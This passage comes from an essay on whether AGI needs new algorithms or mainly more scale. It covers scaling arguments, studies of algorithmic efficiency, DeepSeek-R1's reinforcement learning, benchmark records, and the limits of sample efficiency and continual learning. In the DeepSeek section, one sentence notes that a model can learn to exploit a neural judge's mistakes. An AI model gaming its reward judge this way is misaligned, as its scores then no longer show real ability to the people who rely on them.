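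He also expected later models to move beyond GPT-3's design, which he called an old approach with known flaws. He imagined a successor trained on video, images and robotics as well as text, with planning and reinforcement learning added. In an October 2025 note, he judged that the field had roughly gone in that direction.

### The bitter lesson

People who think scale is enough often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods work best in the end because computers keep getting cheaper. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but progress later stalls, and a method that makes better use of computing power overtakes theirs.

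The first example in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. In 1997 a program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs mastered Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, while modern networks learn most of what they need.

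Sutton concluded that search and learning seem able to use any amount of computation. He wrote that the contents of minds are endlessly complicated, so programmers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover those contents. His argument supports the claim that the built-in part should be general and probably fairly simple.

Sutton didn't claim that anyone had found the right meta-methods, and his own examples include several changes of algorithm. Speech recognition went from hand-built rules to statistical models and then to deep learning, so its progress took more than running the original statistical models on bigger computers. A critic of language models can accept every example in the essay and still think that a better learning method is missing, as Sutton now does.

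His history may also be somewhat selective, because we hear less about general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. But the essay is a fair warning against trying to reach human-level intelligence by programming in what people know.

### Saying that the game is over

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, went much further than Sutton. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote on Twitter, in a thread that The Next Web reprinted in full. He was defending Gato, a DeepMind system that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry, after a columnist compared it to a games console with 600 stored games.

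The rest of the thread makes the claim less extreme. De Freitas wanted models that were bigger, but also safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and innovative data. He said that solving these problems would deliver AGI. He thought researchers could do without philosophical arguments about whether networks need symbols, but said research on these problems was needed, and named S4, a new architecture for long sequences, as an example. His "scale" therefore included inventing new architectures, which most people would count as finding new algorithms.

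The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, replied that nobody yet knew how to build a machine as flexible as a person. He acknowledged that de Freitas didn't think size alone was enough, but complained that Gato, like earlier systems, mixed flashes of brilliance with complete incomprehension. He took such mistakes as a sign that something basic was wrong. But mistakes of this kind can't settle the matter, because more training sometimes removes them.

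OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known statement of confidence in January 2025, when he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense of the term. According to TIME, the company has usually defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Altman didn't say what the method was or why he was confident in it. Knowing how to build AGI could mean having every algorithm, or having a research plan likely to produce the missing ones. He presumably knew of unpublished results, but he also runs a company that raises money on the promise of AGI. By itself, the sentence is mainly evidence of what OpenAI's leadership believed.

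### Amodei's seven ingredients

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended this argument more fully in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In 2017 he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever new techniques matter very little. He told Patel that he still held that hypothesis.

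Amodei recalled listing seven things that matter: the amount of computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, two factors related to numerical stability, and a goal that can keep driving improvement as training grows. Predicting text and earning rewards through reinforcement learning are both such goals. He said that reinforcement learning now improves steadily with more training, as text prediction did, both in mathematics competitions and on many other kinds of task.

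He also described seeing models generalize better when they trained on broader data. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and didn't do well on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a much wider selection of text from the internet and could complete patterns it had never seen, such as estimating the price of a house from a list of sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way once it covers enough different tasks.

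If Amodei is right, the core algorithms are known and the companies can afford to run them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that models amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive in one to two years, and he gave a 90 per cent chance that they would arrive within ten. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said that skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to others.

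Amodei's hypothesis is a little too easy to defend. Reinforcement learning fits his list because it supplies another goal, and a future technique might fit for a similar reason. Testing the hypothesis would require saying in advance which discoveries would count against it. A good candidate would be a method that let a small model learn from a few examples what large models learn from trillions of tokens, since it wouldn't fit anything on his list.

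Amodei agreed that the amount of text models need is a "genuine puzzle", but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. A model starts from random numbers, whereas a baby's brain has regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore thinks of training as something between human evolution and a person's learning. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from the text it is given, called its context, which may run to a million tokens.

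This answer is hard to reconcile with the argument from the genome. If evolution gave us mainly a compact learning algorithm and little knowledge, then training a model on trillions of words is a strange substitute for evolution, because training doesn't change the model's learning algorithm, gradient descent. The two arguments are compatible only if training produces a second, better way of learning inside the network. GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a few examples suggests that this happens to some extent. We have to look at what trained models can do to find out whether it goes far enough, because we can't judge that from the simplicity of their code.

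### One idea short, or six

Several well-known people accept much of this case but think a few ideas are missing. Carmack said in 2023 that nobody knew how to build AGI, and that it was "not a simple matter of engineering". He thought about half a dozen insights were still needed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had given him about 40 papers to read when Carmack was learning the subject, and told him they contained 90 per cent of what mattered. Carmack found most of the ideas fairly simple once he understood them, and expected the remaining ones to be simple too.

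He said that existing systems lacked associative memory, goals and planning, and a way to combine the different kinds of learning, among other things. He suspected that some useful ideas dated from the 1970s to the 1990s and had failed only because computers were too slow. So he thought the algorithms were simple but only partly known, and he expected enough computing power to run them to be widely available within a decade. He gave a 60 per cent chance that a machine would show clear signs of general intelligence by 2030. His figure of six insights was an impression, and he offered no way to count the insights or tell when researchers had found one.

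A writer who posts as lsusr was more doubtful about existing methods. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* considers four possible reasons why nobody has built a superintelligence. It rejects a shortage of data, because the internet has more data than a genome and a human life combined. It rejects a shortage of hardware, though lsusr doubts that more hardware would bring existing algorithms to human level. It also rejects the idea that the program is too complicated to write. The remaining explanation is missing theory, because nobody knows how mammalian brains learn.

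lsusr suspected that the core algorithm would fit in a handful of papers about as long and difficult as Einstein's from 1905, and called this "just gut instinct". A working artificial mouse brain would be most of the achievement, with language an easy addition. lsusr put the chance that a start-up could eventually run the algorithm on ordinary hardware at more than 50 per cent. This is almost the reverse of the case for AIXI, since the algorithm would be simple and affordable but nobody would know it.

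Commenters raised two good objections to the post. Some said human intelligence might depend on a very complicated algorithm that evolution happened to find, in which case researchers could build something else instead. Others thought there might be more than one route, so either larger versions of existing systems or better algorithms could work. Language also turned out to be less of a final step than lsusr expected, because language models became fluent without anyone first building an artificial mouse.

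Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, thinks even less is missing. In January, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* whether the limits of language models were built into the approach. Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and suggested they would involve continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. He was sure that large models would be a key part of AGI, but left open whether they would be the only part. If pressed, he would bet that scaling existing ideas wasn't enough.

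Hassabis defines AGI as a machine with all the cognitive abilities of people, including the kind of creativity that led Einstein to general relativity, and he would add physical skills. Someone with a lower standard could therefore agree with him about what today's methods can do and still say that no breakthrough is needed.

In that interview he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had shortened this to two or three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In April, between these forecasts, he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as problems that researchers still had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He may have shortened his forecast because he expects the missing algorithms to come sooner, not because he thinks they are already known.

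Hassabis and de Freitas may disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both their lists include better memory, but de Freitas called it a problem of scale and Hassabis called it a possible breakthrough. Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that scaling up current methods "involves innovation". What they call an invention doesn't affect how soon it will arrive. It matters more whether larger versions of today's systems will acquire the missing abilities through training, or whether someone has to change how those systems learn.

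## How much recent progress came from new algorithms

If researchers have had the core algorithms for years, the methods of 2012 or 2017 should reach today's abilities when given today's computation and data. If those methods would fall far short, later inventions were essential, and the field may need more of them.

Nobody has run this test, because it would cost as much as training a leading model and produce a model nobody would use. Researchers have instead compared old and new methods on small models, or inferred the gains from the published results of large ones. They usually measure an improvement by the computation it saves. For example, a method that reaches the same skill with a third of the training computation counts as a threefold gain in efficiency.

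*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. This gain may not have come from a steady stream of inventions.

### Taking out the improvements

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They started with a small modern version of the transformer, the attention-based design introduced in 2017. They undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well.

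No single change reduced training efficiency by as much as a factor of two. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking too much. Replacing the modern optimizer, which sets how far each parameter moves after backpropagation, with a simpler one reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.67. Using an older way of encoding each word's position in the text reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and using an older formula inside the units reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Changing how the step size varies during training made almost no difference.

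Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made since 2017 predicts that a transformer without any of them would need 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one improvement at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

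They also tested an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which was a standard choice for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

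The gap widens because the two designs benefit differently from computation. Some error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest fell in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore removes 19 per cent of the transformer's avoidable error but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times as much, an LSTM needs

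10^(0.093 / 0.067), or about 24 times as much.

The transformer's lead grows about 2.4-fold each time its computation grows tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. (DeepMind's Gopher had already used about 40 times as much.) At that scale, an LSTM would need 3,360 times as much computation as a modern transformer. This is the product of three factors. Switching to a 2017-style transformer accounts for a factor of 352, balancing parameters and text properly, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, for 3.7, and everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted, including mixture-of-experts designs, for 2.6.

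The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small inventions might account for the gap, but so might errors in the extrapolation. The largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters, and changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Engineers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort with large LSTMs.

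Extending the same lines to today's largest training runs, which use around 10^26 operations, gives a very rough answer to the original question. To predict text as well as a modern transformer trained at that scale, an LSTM would need about 10^31 operations, or 100,000 times as many. A 2017-style transformer with the right balance of text and parameters would need only about three times as many as the modern one, or perhaps six times if the modern one also used a mixture of experts. So the claim that size was the only thing missing was probably wrong in 2012 but may have been nearly right in 2017, at least about predicting text.

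### One invention, growing returns

If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, a single invention can look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers, because the example includes no new inventions.

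Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the same study to work out how much efficiency would have risen without larger computers. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose an estimated 21,400-fold as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, and most of that gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

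By the same reasoning, Gundlach and colleagues may have given later inventions too little credit. They assumed a fixed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both found that the gain keeps growing with scale.

Good algorithms are hard to recognize without a lot of computation. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago found that the largest past advances needed a lot of it to develop and validate. A better algorithm than the transformer could therefore already be in print, having done badly in a small experiment. It would be known in the sense of being published, but that wouldn't help anyone build a machine.

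### Three, six or sixty times a year

Other estimates put yearly progress much higher. The 2024 estimate is just under threefold a year, with a plausible range for the halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. A critic has calculated that correcting this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

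*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures abilities instead. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. To separate the effect of computation from everything else, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share methods and data. On average, multiplying computation by e (about 2.72) raised a model's score on the scale by 0.168.

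Among leading models, the capability available from a fixed amount of computation rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from computation alone would take about six times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)), so efficiency improved about sixfold a year. But this estimate is based on twelve Llama models. One model family alone gives a fourfold yearly improvement and another gives twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

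The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, got higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by tracking the least computation needed to match an earlier model's ability. For models from 2023 to 2025, that amount typically fell 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold with a different way of averaging. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models did better than a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation.

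Matching an existing model can be much easier than building the first one of its kind, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. MIRI's method doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such small models. MIRI also tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, at their highest effort. These models may need less training to reach a given score, but they use more computation for each answer.

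A reader of the full post on LessWrong objected that the results varied too much to trust. Yearly efficiency gains ranged from 2.1-fold at one level of ability to about 30,000-fold at another. The method looks for the model that used the least computation at each level, so one bad estimate of a model's computation can distort the trend. The post's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

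These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things, and none of them isolates algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for improvements in everything in training apart from computation, but notes that this is odd. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two look fairly similar as algorithms. Old inventions whose benefits have grown could explain part of this gain, and better data could explain much of the rest.

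### Old recipes with new data

Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on every combination of recipe and collection, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 data. The models then took ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

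Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from far more of the web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

When the recipe and the data changed together, efficiency improved about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the combined gain is smaller than separate tests suggest.

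Their result supports the view that the algorithms were already good enough. Choosing better text doesn't change a network's learning rule, and data quality was already on Amodei's list of seven ingredients. But the models were small, trained with at most 10^19 operations. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room for both useful and useless text.

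They also warn against dismissing the work on recipes. Large training runs can fail in ways that small ones don't, such as when corrections grow out of control or the computers run out of memory. Many inventions since 2017 were meant to prevent these failures, and they save little computation in small experiments. A 2017-style transformer might therefore need three times as much computation in theory but fail to train at all in practice.

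### Rewarding correct answers

These experiments leave out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may have contributed more than anything else to recent progress. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes DeepSeek's version of this method. The researchers started with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it mathematics and programming problems. The model had to write out its reasoning and then give an answer, but the researchers gave it no examples of good reasoning. A simple program checked the answer, for instance by comparing it with the correct one or running the code, and checked that the response followed the required format.

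The model answers each problem several times. If only the first of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct attempt a score of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely, and limits the size of each step.

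This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, according to the original version of the paper. During training, the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that it also mixed languages and that its output was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore combined reinforcement learning with training on example answers for the finished model, R1.

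Much of this was old. Turing had already proposed teaching his child machine through rewards. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of PPO, which dates from 2017. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how well the first is likely to do, while DeepSeek's version saves computation by using the group's average reward instead. The exact formula doesn't seem essential. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists projects that used different algorithms to train models in much the same way, though several started from small models that had already learned from R1's answers.

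The biggest change was in the model that received the rewards. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward without help. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten tries has an 81 per cent chance. Epoch AI thinks this kind of training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

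But DeepSeek still had to work out what to reward, and making GPT-3 larger would not have settled that. It considered rewarding each step of the reasoning but gave this up, because steps are hard to define and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it also avoided using a neural network to judge the answers in its first experiment, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

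Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training computation would have. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The rate of progress on that scale nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, but the best estimate for when it sped up is April 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out.

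DeepSeek mostly used an old learning algorithm at a larger scale, which supports the known-algorithms claim. But it also shows a weakness in the claim, because researchers may have all the core algorithms and still not know what to do with them. They had PPO in 2017 and large language models by 2020, and it still took years before anyone released a model that combined them this way.

### Less computation, better model

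Two OpenAI models from 2025 come closest to a direct comparison between size and method. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the company's largest model at the time and relied mainly on pretraining. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August, probably took less total computation to train, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

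GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly better. It scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the usual rate. If Epoch's estimate is right, this improvement did not come from more training computation.

The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train either model, and GPT-5 can use far more on each answer. GPT-5 may also have benefited indirectly from the computation used to train GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI sees some chance that o3, a reasoning model released between the two, was trained partly on GPT-4.5's output.

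### Records without explanations

Since then, scores have risen rapidly on tests designed to be hard for machines. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

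The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if they had made 42 per cent of the original tier impossible, a perfect solver would still have scored 58 per cent.

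ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar, game-like environment by acting in it, without instructions. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5 per cent, by the foundation's revised figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

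The foundation obtained these last two scores with its own standard software for connecting models to the test. It also tested Astra with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score for comparisons with other companies' models.

The remarkable rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months is little help in deciding whether the core algorithms were already known. Astra might be a much larger network than its predecessors, or it might have had far more reinforcement learning on similar tasks. OpenAI might also have changed the architecture or found a better learning method. Any of these could produce the same score, and the company hasn't disclosed enough to tell them apart. To separate their effects, someone would have to change one factor while keeping the others fixed, as Gundlach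 and colleagues did with their small models.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a partial exception because they come from the same model. The 37-point difference between them came from the software around the model, so at least 37 points of the higher, near-perfect score did not come from the size of the network.

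## What critics say is still missing

Test scores can't settle whether a core algorithm is missing, so critics usually point to two weaknesses in how machines learn. Language models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more experience than people do. They also stop learning when their training ends, while people learn throughout their lives. If larger models trained in the same way would keep both weaknesses, size is not the main thing missing.

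### A hundred million words

Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many as a child needs. In *Can AI Match the Human Brain?* (2024), the Stanford neuroscientist Surya Ganguli calculated that a person would need 24,000 years to read one trillion words.

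These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because no child learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from 100 million words. A fairer test is to give a model only as much text as a child gets and see what it learns. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025, training has been limited to ten passes over the text.

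One of the competition's main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and their combined judgments score 96.

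The gap in basic grammar is fairly small. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on the BLiMP grammar test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Large models evidently need most of their extra text for something other than basic grammar.

Models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is tall is smiling" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one gives "Is the boy who tall is smiling?" Children rarely hear sentences that would teach them the difference, but they have more or less adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million words. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words barely beat chance on questions like this, and those trained on more text did no better.

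The kind of text made little difference either. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

The 2025 competition brought little progress. In the 100-million-word category, the winner averaged 58.4 on a set of language tasks, while a version of the previous year's winning model averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word category, the winner beat the older model by one point. The most effective entries changed the network's design or what it had to predict. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Chinese competition, whose winners also trained their model to predict pinyin, the spelling of Chinese sounds in Roman letters. Better algorithms can therefore get more out of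 the same text, but nobody has come close to a thousandfold gain. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth main edition, which adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

### What evolution supplied

One reply is that people have a head start, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years developing their brains. Ganguli answers that people inherit all of this through their DNA, which he says holds only about 700 megabytes, the equivalent of 600 million words. Adding the 100 million words of a lifetime brings the total to 700 million, less than a thousandth of a trillion.

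Ganguli's calculation limits how much knowledge evolution could have built in, but not how useful that knowledge is. A few thousand bits that specify a good learning rule could be more useful than a large store of facts. But in that case evolution found a better learning rule than the one machines use, which is what the critics say is missing. The reply may therefore explain the human advantage without showing that machines share it.

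Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), accepts part of the reply. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that evolution probably helps people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had by then spent most of his life in his parents' house. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which their ancestors never did, so he concluded that people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

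Mathematics could still draw on older abilities, such as judging quantities and navigating. So Sutskever's argument is suggestive, but it would be stronger if someone showed that people learn efficiently in a subject unrelated to anything their ancestors did.

Steven Byrnes also doubts that evolution built anything like millions of lifetimes of experience into the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he accepts that evolution tuned the brain's wiring and learning settings, but he expects that a small team of programmers could find suitable settings by trial and error. The programmers would first need to know which algorithm to tune, however.

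### Sight and action

People also learn by looking at and handling things, which a word count leaves out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has often made this point in talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, about twice as much data as a language model gets from 15 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each.

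But most visual input is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and grow up with ordinary intelligence, so vision can't be what makes up for the missing trillions of words. Touch, hearing and the freedom to experiment might do more.

Adding pictures to small language models hasn't helped much so far. BabyLM's 2025 category for text with images had one entry, which averaged 26.7 on the visual tests, while the organizers' own models averaged over 49. A paper in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models trained on images as well as text did worse on language-only tests. These are weak tests of the idea, though, because a model can't experiment with a captioned photograph the way a child can drop a toy to see what happens.

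Teaching probably explains some of the gap too. Ganguli pointed out that once he teaches his son a method for solving a type of mathematics problem, the boy can solve new ones without seeing millions of examples. Large collections of text are also repetitive. Ganguli and his colleagues found that choosing examples that add something new can make errors fall much faster as the amount of data grows. So machines could learn more efficiently through better teaching material as well as better learning rules.

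### Learning from the prompt

A trained model can learn from very few examples placed in its prompt. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model learned to translate between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that models learn mostly from the translated sentences in such books and little from the grammar explanations, but a few hundred sentences is still very little data.

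Amodei suggests that training partly stands in for evolution. If so, critics should compare a person with the trained model, which learns quickly. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar rules of ARC-AGI-3, which supports this.

But a model needs a lot of training text before it can learn quickly from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that their small models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as much as a child hears. What a model learns from a prompt also doesn't carry over to the next conversation, so one that has learned Kalamang from a book must be given the book again.

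### Why new training damages old skills

A model would have to change its parameters to remember Kalamang permanently, and this can damage what it has already learned. For example, suppose a network has three weights and outputs the sum of those whose inputs are switched on. The first two weights are 1, and the third, which is spare, is 0. An old skill switches on the first two inputs and requires the answer 2, which the network gives.

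A new skill switches on the first and third inputs and needs the answer 3. The network gives 1, which is 2 too low. The two active weights contribute equally to the error, so backpropagation raises each by 1, to 2 and 1. The new skill now works, but the old one gives 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 2.

The network had room for both skills, since leaving the first weight at 1 and raising the spare one to 2 would have taught the new skill without affecting the old one. But the error in the new task carries no information about what the old task requires. Spare storage helps only if the learning rule preserves the weights the old skill depends on. For the same reason, the brain's spare capacity wouldn't by itself explain how people avoid this kind of forgetting.

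The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with new ones, so that any damage to earlier learning shows up as an error that training can correct. A reader of the newsletter Transformer pointed out that developers can update a model this way without retraining it on everything. But they have to keep suitable old examples and use computation to train on them at every update, so a model that learned something new every minute would be retraining on old examples much of the time.

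Teaching a real language model new facts can severely damage its older knowledge. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught a model new facts and tested it on what it knew before. Updating all its parameters cut its score by 89 per cent. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, cut it by 71 per cent. They also gave the model a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts just as well, and its score on the old ones fell by only 11 per cent.

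Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new things. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on through 2,000 pairs. Although the network didn't have to remember earlier pairs, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent at the end, about what a network with no middle layers would achieve. Regularly resetting a few of the least useful units prevented most of the loss.

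### Learning at several speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a more general answer. An ordinary language model holds information in its context, which changes with every token, and in its parameters, which don't change after training. The researchers designed a model called Hope, in which different groups of parameters change at different rates. The fastest change as the model reads, and the slowest change only after a great deal of text. A passing detail can then fade without disturbing long-standing knowledge, while information that keeps coming up can reach the slower parameters.

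The paper also changes how memories update. Some earlier designs add each new association to the existing ones. If the memory returns 5 for a name and the correct value is now 7, adding them gives 12. The delta rule first subtracts the value the memory currently returns for that name, so the result is 7. *Nested Learning* builds a similar correction into gradient descent. It also notes that training methods usually keep a running average of recent corrections, called momentum, which developers discard when training ends. Losing this record may make it harder for the model to learn new skills later.

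When Google published the design, it reported that a 1.3-billion-parameter Hope averaged about 57 per cent on common tests of language and everyday reasoning, compared with about 52 per cent for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. Titans, an earlier Google design, also scored nearly 57, so most of that lead wasn't new. Other tests measured how well Hope could find facts in long texts and answer questions about medical records and scientific papers.

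These results show that the design works at a small scale, but they are far from testing whether a model can learn a job over several months. Large models might gain more from the design, as they did from the transformer, or they might gain nothing. If models need something like Hope to learn continually, the critics were right that the learning algorithm had to change.

### Notes instead of learning

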